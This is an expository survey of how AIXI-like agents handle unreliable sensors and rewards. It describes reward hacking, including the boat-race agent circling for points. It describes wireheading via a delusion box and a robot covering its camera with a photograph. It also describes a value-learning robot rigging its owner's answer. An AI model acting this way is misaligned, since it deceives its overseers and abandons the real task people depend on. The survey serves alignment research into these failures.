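Four sensors can reveal a shared fault. If a single hidden bit explains all the agreement, multiplying the table's last-column value for sensors 1 and 2 by the value for sensors 3 and 4 gives $v_1 v_2 v_3 v_4$, and every other pairing gives the same product. Suppose cameras 1 and 2 look directly at the kitchen floor, with 90% and 80% accuracy as before, while cameras 3 and 4 look through a greasy pane. The view through the pane matches the floor only 60% of the time, but cameras 3 and 4 each report that view with 95% accuracy. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives a product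 of 0.389. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives 0.016, so one hidden bit cannot explain the data.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, study such a group as a "cartel" of advisers who all promote the same false answer. They prove that a cartel shows up in the correlations as a second common cause. Their method for combining the advice still works if the cartel is small enough. In the kitchen, two cameras are behind the greasy pane and two are in front of it. The data show that each pair follows a different thing, but the formulas stay the same if the floor and the pane trade places, so they can't identify which pair is following the floor. If three cameras were behind the pane and two in front of it, siding with the majority would mean mistaking the grease for something on the floor.

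### Testing a sensor by acting

Suppose a robot's camera never moves and always shows a dark spot in the middle of the picture. A stain on the floor and a speck on the lens explain this equally well. If the robot can turn the camera, a stain should leave the middle of the picture and a speck should stay there. The two explanations then predict different percepts after the same action, so they are different environments in AIXI's class. If the robot's software is right 95% of the time about whether the spot has moved, each turn after which it judges that the spot stayed put multiplies the odds in favour of the speck by 19, and three such turns multiply them by 6,859.

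AIXI can run this experiment without help if it expects turning the camera to increase its reward. A robot with a dogmatic prior expects to lose all reward if it departs from its routine, so it would never turn the camera.

No experiment can detect a consistent swap of the names for the world's states, though. Suppose the robot presses a button labelled "on", after which a light sensor reads 1 nine times out of ten. Either the button turns the lamp on and the sensor works, or it turns the lamp off and the sensor is inverted. An engineer can rule out the second account because she knows how the button is wired. To AIXI, the button is only a symbol on the action tape, and both accounts predict the same readings after every sequence of presses.

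The data also cannot separate two models that disagree only about actions the agent never takes. *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post on LessWrong, describes an agent that runs on a physical computer, with one wire for input and one for output. In the first model, the agent's chosen actions set the signals on the output wire. In the second, the laws of physics determine those signals, and the agent's choices are not an input to the model. Because the agent is itself a physical machine, both models reproduce its history perfectly. They differ only about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, which it cannot test because it only observes the results of actions it takes.

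The post estimates that the second model is about 10,000 bits shorter because it does not have to specify where the output wire is. One commenter objected that AIXI's complexity penalty adds basically nothing for actions. This objection answers only part of the argument, because a program that simulates the whole universe still needs some bits to specify where the actions enter.

### Assumptions from outside the data

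Veterinarians use outside information to identify single readings as probable errors. Lewis and Torgerson describe a farm with 118 cattle in a part of England where bovine tuberculosis is rare. After one animal fails the routine skin test, they use that test's known error rates to estimate that about 1% of the herd is infected. A second test, on blood, detects 90.9% of infected animals and correctly clears 96.5% of healthy ones. If another animal fails the blood test, the probability that it is infected is only 20%, so the result is most likely a false alarm.

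The calculation relies on error rates from earlier studies, which may not apply, since a test's accuracy varies from one population to another. AIXI could also learn such rates, perhaps by reading a veterinary journal through its camera, and it would come to rely on them if they helped it predict later percepts, such as post-mortem results.

The robot could not learn from its percepts that most sensors are better than chance, if the alternative is that every sensor is inverted and every 0 in the world is really a 1. Nor could it learn that a reading of "on" means the lamp is on. Neither assumption changes the probability of any percept, so no percept can be evidence for or against it. A designer who needs the robot to be right about the lamp itself has to specify what the sensor readings mean. Otherwise, the robot's interpretation will depend on which program happens to be shorter.

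## Simulations of AIXI-like agents with unreliable observations

No computer can run AIXI, so nobody can observe how it would interpret a faulty sensor. Researchers have instead built small agents that approximate AIXI's two parts, a weighted mixture of environments for predicting percepts and a search through future actions, in forms a computer can handle. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness et al., 2011) describes the best-known of these agents and tests it on several tasks with incomplete information, including a game in which 15% of the readings are false.

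### Context trees in place of programs

Whereas AIXI's mixture contains every program, the 2011 agent's contains only context trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the most recent bits. The agent reads the history backwards, taking one branch of the tree for a 1 and the other for a 0, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. In one small example, that probability is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the history ends in 10, and 0.5 if it ends in 00.

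Each leaf learns its probability by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in its context, it gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

so one zero and three ones give 3.5/5, or 0.7. A tree's prior weight halves with every bit needed to describe its shape. The tree with three leaves takes five bits and starts with a weight of 1/32.

There are far too many trees to store separately, but a recursion adds them all up:

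$$P^{n} = \tfrac12\, P^{n}_{\text{leaf}} + \tfrac12\, P^{n0} P^{n1}$$

Here $P^{n}_{\text{leaf}}$ is the probability of the bits seen in the context at node $n$, computed from the counts at that node, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two contexts that look one bit further back. At the root, $P$ equals the weighted sum over all trees up to the maximum depth. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so the update is fast. Like AIXI, the agent predicts only percepts and takes its actions as given.

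For planning, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture instead of summing over all of them. At each point $h$ in an imagined future, it next tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

$\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward over earlier samples in which the agent took this action at this point, $T$ is the number of samples, $m$ is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The second term favours actions with few samples, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly it does so.

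The agent also updates its mixture along each imagined future and restores it afterwards. Listening to a sensor can therefore look worthwhile even if listening itself reduces reward, because the imagined reading changes what the agent would do next.

### The Tiger problem

In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen, losing 1 point and hearing the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85. In the usual version, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) specifies in full, the tiger moves to a random door whenever the agent opens one.

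This is the hidden-bit example with a higher error rate and a penalty for mistakes. One report gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 on the tiger's position, but opening the other door would still lose 6.5 points on average. When one door has two more reports than the other, the odds are 32 to 1 and opening gains 6.7 points on average. The rules of the game give the long-run score of several simple strategies:

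| Strategy | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|
| Open a random door without listening | −45 |
| Listen once, then trust the report | −3.75 |
| Listen forever | −1 |
| Open when one door leads by two reports | 1.08 |
| Open when one door leads by three reports | 0.98 |

A lead of two is the rule that gives the best possible long-run average. Veness and colleagues measured an average of 1.12 over 5,000 cycles. Luck alone typically shifts an average over that many cycles by about 0.14, so the agent's score is consistent with the optimum.

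The agent needed a lot of training to reach this performance. It acted at random 99% of the time at first, and still about 8% of the time after 25,000 cycles. The evaluation switched random actions off and let the agent sample 25,000 possible futures before each move, which took 10.6 seconds per move. In the learning curves, the agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task in the comparison, and Active-LZ learned much more slowly.

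The other tasks with incomplete information gave these results:

| Task | Limits of the observations | Cycles of training | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | Always the same | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Different places can look alike | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 15% of reports are false | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | As in Tiger, but listening works only while seated | 50,000 | 3.97 |
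| 4×4 grid | Always the same | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is out of sight | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

Only the two Tiger tasks contain false readings. In the others, the observations leave things out but are accurate.

Extended Tiger also shows that an agent needs good planning as well as a good model of its sensor. The agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door, and the gold is worth 30 points. An agent with the same kind of learned model but a simpler planner, which looks less carefully at sequences of actions, scored −0.97, about what it would get by listening forever. In the ordinary game, the simpler planner scored 1.11, almost as much as the full one.

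### What the agent learned about the sensor

In the Tiger problem, an agent that either trusted single reports or ignored them could not have scored above 1. Veness and colleagues' agent must usually have waited for reports to agree and let a contradictory report cancel an earlier one. This is an inference from its score, because they did not examine the probabilities inside the trees.

Those trees have no variable for the tiger. After two reports of "left", a well-trained tree predicts gold behind the right door with a probability of about 0.97, and another report of "left" with a probability of about 0.83. It estimates both probabilities by counting what followed similar histories. The agent never has to work out that the sensor errs 15% of the time, although a person could do so from these two numbers.

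*Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) tests a different kind of learner on a variant of the game. The learner's designers specify in advance that there is a tiger, how likely each starting position is and how the game proceeds, so the learner only has to estimate the remaining parameter. Such a learner has an explicit belief about the tiger only because its designers supplied the division between world and sensor.

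The game also makes the sensor unusually easy to check. Opening a door always reveals where the tiger was, through a reward that is never wrong, so the agent can compare thousands of the sensor's reports with the truth. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether the agent would find the sensor's errors if its rewards were equally unreliable.

The trees use at most the last 96 bits, and a Tiger cycle takes 11, so the agent remembers between eight and nine cycles. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Tiger as an example of a task that no fixed number of past steps describes exactly, because the readings never make the tiger's position certain. The convergence proof for the 2011 agent requires that a fixed number of steps be enough, so it does not strictly cover this game. In practice the short memory does little harm, because a player who waits for a lead of two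 readings needs more than eight listens in only about 0.4% of rounds.

### Faults that the trees cannot describe

Suppose instead that the sensor gives a false report on exactly every twentieth listen. AIXI could learn to predict each false report, since the rule is short. The 2011 agent could learn that false reports are rare, but its memory is too short to tell when the next one is due, so it would treat much of this systematic error as random.

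Veness and colleagues suggest fixing this by letting the branches of a tree depend on any yes-or-no question about the history. The question "Is this the twentieth listen?" would solve the example. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) develops an agent with a richer set of such features and tests it on four small tasks and a simulated epidemic. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), that agent selects its features at the start and cannot change them later. More data will therefore not help if nobody has supplied a feature that captures the fault.

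The Tiger result also doesn't address the worry about a crackpot AIXI. Every context tree adjusts its probabilities as the counts grow, so the mixture contains no rigid theory that could keep attributing its failed predictions to sensor error, while AIXI's class contains many. The 2011 agent's success is evidence that Bayesian learning can discount a bad reading when the alternatives are few and well behaved, but it is weak evidence about what happens when every program is a candidate.

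The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ hidden states, in which the agent learned to find food and avoid ghosts from 16-bit observations. Even so, Veness and his co-authors thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### Mazes with unreliable rewards

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presented browser simulations that compare AIXI with several variants. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reported further experiments with the same software. The results are early because these were the first experiments to compare the variants, and they used small mazes and agents that usually planned only six cycles ahead.

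The standard maze has 10 by 10 tiles. The agent receives four bits that always correctly show which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile looks like any empty tile but contains a dispenser that gives 100 points 75% of the time. The uncertainty is in the rewards, but it creates a similar problem to a faulty sensor, because a visit without a reward can mislead the agent about where the dispenser is.

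In the simpler of two hypothesis classes, the agent knows the layout of the maze and considers 100 possible positions for the dispenser. Each cycle without a reward cuts the odds that the dispenser is on the current tile to a quarter of their previous value, so ten such cycles cut them to about a millionth of their starting value. A single reward makes the agent certain that the dispenser is there. Like the Tiger agent, this agent can treat one unfavorable percept as weak evidence.

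One of the variants follows the simplest hypothesis that the data have not refuted. It did better than the Bayesian agent in a maze where the dispenser always gave a reward, but Aslanides reports that it failed when rewards were random. This is probably because the absence of a reward on a tile never strictly refutes the hypothesis that a dispenser is there. An agent that drops a hypothesis only when it is refuted can keep waiting at an empty tile, much like the forgiving agent that keeps its short theory regardless of errors.

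In the second hypothesis class, the agent also has to learn the layout and holds separate beliefs about every tile. The thesis reports a lower average reward than with the simpler class, whereas Aslanides and colleagues report a significantly higher one. Both report that the agent explores more, since finding one dispenser does not rule out another. In the thesis, two agents that ignore reward also earned more of it than the Bayesian agent designed to maximize it, a result Aslanides could not explain.

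### Agents attracted to noise

Those two agents belong to a family of knowledge-seeking agents, which replace the external reward with a measure of how much they learn. Laurent Orseau and others proposed three versions. All predict percepts with a weighted mixture of environments, which assigns the next percept $e$ probability $\xi(e)$. This probability can be low because the agent is unsure which environment it is in or because the environment is random. The Shannon agent collects $-\log \xi(e)$ and the Square agent collects $-\xi(e)$, so both prefer improbable percepts and neither distinguishes uncertainty from randomness. The Kullback-Leibler agent collects the reduction in the entropy of the mixture's weights, which measures how much the percept reduced its uncertainty about the environment.

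Aslanides placed a tile next to the starting position that produced uniformly random percepts from a large set. If the set contained 1,024 percepts, the Shannon agent would gain 10 bits from this tile every cycle, compared with an average of at most 4 bits from the four wall bits on a new tile. The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the noise. The Kullback-Leibler agent gained nothing from it because random percepts did not change its weights, so it explored the maze normally.

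Without the noise tile, the only randomness came from the dispenser. The share of the maze that each agent had explored after 200 cycles, averaged over 50 runs, was as follows (± one standard deviation):

| Agent | Only the dispenser's position unknown | Layout also unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

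In the simpler class, the Kullback-Leibler agent has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser, so it wanders at random. The other two agents stay at the dispenser because its rewards are unpredictable.

The agents use the same rule for updating their beliefs but value different things. A Shannon agent can know exactly how a noise source works and still prefer to watch it, so a better sensor model would not make it stop. AIXI does not have this motive. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI explores only when it expects the information to help it obtain reward, and static does not help unless the agent is rewarded for watching it.

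### A universal agent that predicts only its reward

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI, an agent that predicts rewards but never its observations. For each available action, it predicts the total reward over the next several cycles, and it usually chooses the action with the highest expected total. Kim and Lee prove that its performance eventually comes close to the optimum if its hypothesis class contains the true distribution of these totals.

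Kim and Lee compare a computable version of AIQI, which uses context trees, with the 2011 agent on Kuhn poker, the 4×4 grid and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. Over eight runs per task, AIQI earned more reward in the same computing time. They severely limit the older agent, which samples 40 futures per move in the grid instead of the original 500, and note that it can reach optimal scores with far more computation.

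None of these tasks includes a false reading, so the experiments do not show how AIQI would handle a bad sensor. AIQI learned to play poker without modelling the opponent's hidden card or predicting the next observation, so success at a task with hidden states is weak evidence that an agent represents those states. The Tiger agent's success is likewise weak evidence that it represents where the tiger is.

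## Constructed cases in which the agent controls its own observations

None of the simulated agents could tamper with its own sensors, but the kitchen robot has hands and could tape a photograph of a spotless floor over its camera. If a program computes its reward from the camera image, the robot then gets full reward in every cycle. As with the jammed battery gauge, AIXI could know about the dirt and still have no reason to take the photograph down.

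Researchers have studied this possibility in imaginary environments that are simple enough for someone to work out what an ideal agent would do.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), place a device called a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the environment. In each cycle the agent sends out an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, together with a small program for the box. The box runs the program on the observation that comes from the world and gives the agent the result:

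$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the observation from the world, $d_t$ is the agent's program and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different utility functions, which are rules that assign a value to each history:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
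| Reward-seeking (includes AIXI) | The reward in each percept | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set goal, worth half as much for each cycle of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that rules out as many environments as possible | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per cycle if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per cycle. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, since no reward exceeds 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

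$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that can honestly earn 0.5 per cycle switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that can earn 0.9 switches by the time it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent can use the box as a shortcut. If the box can produce the required observations in 3 cycles and reaching the goal without it takes 10, the box is worth trying whenever its probability of working is above 1/128.

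The prediction-seeking agent makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than learning how the whole world works. Once it knows about the box, it can make the box print the same symbol forever and predict that symbol correctly every time.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to use the box because it wrote the box's program itself. It can't learn anything about the world from the output that it couldn't learn from the original observation, and a constant output hides observations that would rule out more environments. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. An agent can also avoid the box without caring about the floor. In Aslanides' mazes, two agents with similar motives stopped exploring to watch a source of random noise.

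Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because they could not prove every step. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly certain that the box exists, which an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never do. But the argument about reward does not depend on the agent's prior. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued before them that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, whatever its users were trying to teach it.

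The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can use the box only by replacing their observations, which stops them from seeing the real environment. The reward-seeking agent replaces only its reward, so it can still observe the dirty floor accurately.

### True reward and observed reward

An agent can also come across a false reward without setting out to create one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which produces the maximum reading. They also cite a real case from 2016, in which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored well but lost every race.

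In their model, each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

$C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing where the sensor works. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it sees only the observed reward. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

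Without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every environment. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward of each state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function compensates, so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns an average true reward of 0.8 in one, it earns 0.2 in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. In the shower example, the robot can't find out whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

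Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that at most $q$ states have false rewards, that the agent can go to any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. Even when at most two states have false rewards, both agents can have an average regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might have false rewards. For 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

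The second agent fails because it eventually settles on the state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward. In some environment that fits all its data, that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. This result concerns the worst environment in the class, to which a sensible prior might assign low probability. Still, it shows that an agent can aim to maximize the right quantity and lack the data to do so.

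### Checking one state from another

In the shower example, the robot receives information about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, such as by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

In one example, there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false information. If the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, because otherwise both states would be giving false information. An ordinary reward-seeking agent learns about each state only from that state. If it observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, it can't tell whether both readings are correct, both states are worth 0, or both are worth 1.

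In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it gets reports of that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ different states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most three states are corrupt, for example, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four must be correct. If every state meets this condition, the average regret of the agent that maximizes true reward goes to zero.

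The theorem doesn't solve the problem for AIXI, because an agent that maximizes observed reward could hear the same reports, conclude that the shower's reward is false, and still stay in the shower. Solving the problem requires both the richer data and an agent whose utility refers to the true reward.

Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human life and careful evaluations by a supervisor could realistically supply enough reports. They are less hopeful about an agent that infers people's values from their actions, because those actions mostly reveal the value of states near the current one. If the agent systematically misperceives the person's actions in one state, it may have no other state from which to correct the mistake.

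The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its current state and cannot influence the corruption. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if either assumption fails. The delusion box violates both, because a robot with one could forge all seven reports and any evidence about where it was.

### A gridworld with one false reward

Everitt and colleagues also simulated agents that receive no additional reports. Their proposed remedy is quantilisation, an idea of Jessica Taylor's. The agent explores, lists the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If good states far outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the assumptions that made the problem easier, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the right threshold keeps the average regret below about 0.06.

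They tested this in a small grid, using the same software as Aslanides' mazes. Each goal tile has a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An empty tile gives 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. These are the average rewards after a million cycles, over 100 runs:

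| Agent | Observed, 1 goal tile | True, 1 goal tile | Observed, 4 goal tiles | True, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

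Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents did about as well as a random choice among five tiles, which gives an average true reward of 0.72. With one goal tile, a random choice between two tiles should give 0.45, but the agent with the highest threshold got only 0.049. It must have ended up on the corrupt tile far more often than its definition implies. Runs varied widely because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

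Quantilisation works without identifying the false reward, by making the agent pursue its observed reward less strongly. It therefore gives no protection if most high-reward states are corrupt.

### Utility computed from a model

A more direct repair is to define the utility function on the world rather than on the percepts. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, motivates this with the example of his dogs. He cares about their happiness, and when they are out of sight, he judges how they are doing from his mental model of the house. He would avoid anything that made the model inaccurate.

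His agent works in two steps. It first finds the single most probable program $q$ that explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the program's hidden states:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states. For the kitchen robot, $u_q$ could measure how much of the floor is clean in $z$. Hanging up the photograph then doesn't increase the robot's utility, because its model still contains the dirty floor. The model can account for the clean-looking images because the history also includes the action of hanging up the photograph.

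Hibbard's worked example has three hidden bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$, and it earns a utility of 1 whenever its guess equals $r$. In each cycle, $r$ takes the old value of $s$, and $v$ takes the old value of $r$. The new $s$ is the XOR of the old $r$ and $v$, flipped 1% of the time. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both of its observations.

The agent can always guess correctly if it leaves its observations alone, because $r$ is the $s$ it saw one cycle earlier. If it overwrites them, it doesn't see the 1% changes, which accumulate. After 70 cycles of this its guesses would be right about 72% of the time, and after several hundred they would be little better than chance. Hibbard therefore concludes that the agent will not use the box.

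The agent avoids the box here because it needs fresh information. If the bits always followed their rule, an agent that had learned the rule would no longer need to observe them and, as Hibbard notes, would place no extra value on doing so. He also says he has shown that his approach works in examples but has not proved it for a broad class of agents.

The harder part is specifying $u_q$ before anyone knows what the program will look like. In the example, the designer describes $r$ as the variable the agent doesn't observe, and exactly one variable in the learned program fits that description. In a real environment, the description might be a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent would have to find that person in its model. If nothing matches, or several things do, the agent may fail. Hibbard assumes that designers will have an algorithm for the matching. He accepts that his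 approach can't work in arbitrary environments but expects it to work in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposal and points out that the agent has to recompute the utility of a whole history as the history grows, because new data can change the model.

The designer's description can also match exactly one variable and still give the agent the wrong value. Suppose the learned program stores the opposite of $r$ and inverts it wherever the other rules use it. This program predicts the same observations, but the description matches the variable that holds the opposite value, so the agent would always guess $r$ wrong. Hibbard's agent rejects this program only because the extra inversions make it longer.

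In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds to the concern about inaccurate models by arguing that they cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This answers the concern about models that predict badly, but not the case of the inverted variable, where the model predicts perfectly.

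### When the model changes

A goal can also lose its meaning when the agent replaces its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses this problem. An agent that knows classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that matches the old definition of an atom, and the agent would then need a way to translate the goal.

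De Blanc's method looks for two maps between the states of the old and new models, one in each direction. Each map can match a state to several states in the other model, with different probabilities. A computer adjusts both maps until either model can replace the other as accurately as possible, both in what the agent would see and in how the states change after each action. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it maps to.

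He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best maps from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

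De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. It also has a weakness if the new model contains something like a delusion box. Suppose the agent discovers a booth at the right of the corridor. The booth has a picture of the right end on its wall, and moving left or right from it has the same results as moving from the real end. The method compares only what the agent sees and how states respond to actions, so it would match the booth with the right end of the old corridor, and standing in the booth would count as success.

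De Blanc observes that AIXI avoids these crises because its goal refers only to percepts, and the set of possible percepts never changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent may manipulate the reward signal that stands in for it.

An AIXI with a goal about the kitchen floor would need that goal translated for every program in its mixture, including programs that compute its percepts but contain nothing resembling a floor. Even when Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a variable that nearly determines the floor's state, someone has to find that variable in each program and work out which of its values means "clean".

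### Agents that learn what to value

Designers could avoid writing down the final goal at all. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposes giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given the agent's history. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $h$ is a complete possible history and $U$ is a utility function from the pool. As the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent judges each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely if that future came about.

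This gives the agent a possible motive to interfere with its own learning. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants clean floors or tidy shelves. Cleaning floors is harder, so the robot can achieve a utility of only 0.4 if he wants clean floors, compared with 0.9 if he wants tidy shelves. If it asks him and then does as he wishes, its expected utility is 0.65. It could also phrase the question so that he always says "shelves". If the designers' rule treats that answer as his true preference, the trick raises the robot's expected utility to 0.9, so the robot will use it.

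The trick fails under a better rule that takes into account how the robot asked. The rigged answer is then no evidence, and the probabilities stay at one half each. Tidying the shelves is worth only 0.45, because there is an even chance that the owner wanted the floors done, so the robot does better by asking honestly. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies when agents that learn their values have this kind of motive to rig the evidence, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

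Dewey's proposal still depends on the designers' rule for $P(U \mid h)$. To treat the sound "shelves" as evidence of what the owner wants, the rule must identify the owner in the robot's percepts and specify how his words relate to his wishes. The utility functions in the pool also assign values to histories of percepts and actions, so for one of them to value clean floors, somebody must have worked out which histories indicate clean floors and which indicate a photograph. Dewey's agent can be uncertain about its goal, but it needs the same link between percepts and world as Hibbard's.

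### Paperclips and pictures of paperclips

Participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether this link is possible. One asked whether it was really impossible in principle to build a version of AIXI that understands the difference between map and territory and values paperclips in the territory over those in the map.

The reply was that any such agent needs a rule for converting the physical state of the world into a number of paperclips. The rule has to give the same count for a thousand paperclips in a box however they are arranged, and despite small differences in their composition. Nothing in the territory marks out which lumps of matter count as paperclips, so the rule is itself a map. On this view, an agent may understand the distinction between map and territory perfectly and still have to act on a map. Another participant agreed, and compared ensuring that an agent maximizes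 the real thing to disproving solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. This participant added that there was no proof that even humans pursue good things and not just convincing imitations of them.

The reply is right that every goal about paperclips needs a counting rule, but a designer can apply that rule to hidden states instead of images, so the agent need not value only the appearance of paperclips. Suppose an agent can either make 100 paperclips or show its camera a film of a million. A rule that counts paperclips in the image scores the film 10,000 times higher, while a rule that counts paperclips in the simulated warehouse on the environment's work tape gives the film a score of zero.

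The comparison with solipsism also sets too high a standard, because an agent that maximizes expected utility can act on probabilities without proof that the warehouse exists. The serious difficulty, which Hibbard left to the designers, is that a rule that counts bent wires in one program may count nothing, or something that isn't a paperclip, in another program that predicts the same percepts.

### AIXI with a general utility function

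If AIXI's reward is replaced with another utility function, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that can act only once and receives a utility of $1-1/t$ for acting at step $t$ always does better by waiting one more step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous on histories, which roughly means that events in the distant future make less and less difference.

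The general version also has to assign a value to histories that break off, because some programs in the mixture stop printing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations. In the first, the agent dies when the history breaks off, so it keeps only the reward it has collected so far. In the second, the hypothesis makes no further predictions and the agent doesn't know what follows. For this case, they consider a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

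The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction. The first step's reward has a weight of one half, and the weight halves at each later step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if a break in the predictions means death. Under the cautious rule it is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation after a break gives a reward of 1 at each step. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a break should coincide with death.

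Their utility functions, like Dewey's, are defined on actions and percepts, not on hidden states. This restricts the possible behaviour less than it seems to, because every policy maximizes some utility function on histories, such as one that rewards the agent for each cycle in which it follows the policy. This is true even of the policy of a robot that never covers its camera and always sweeps the real floor.

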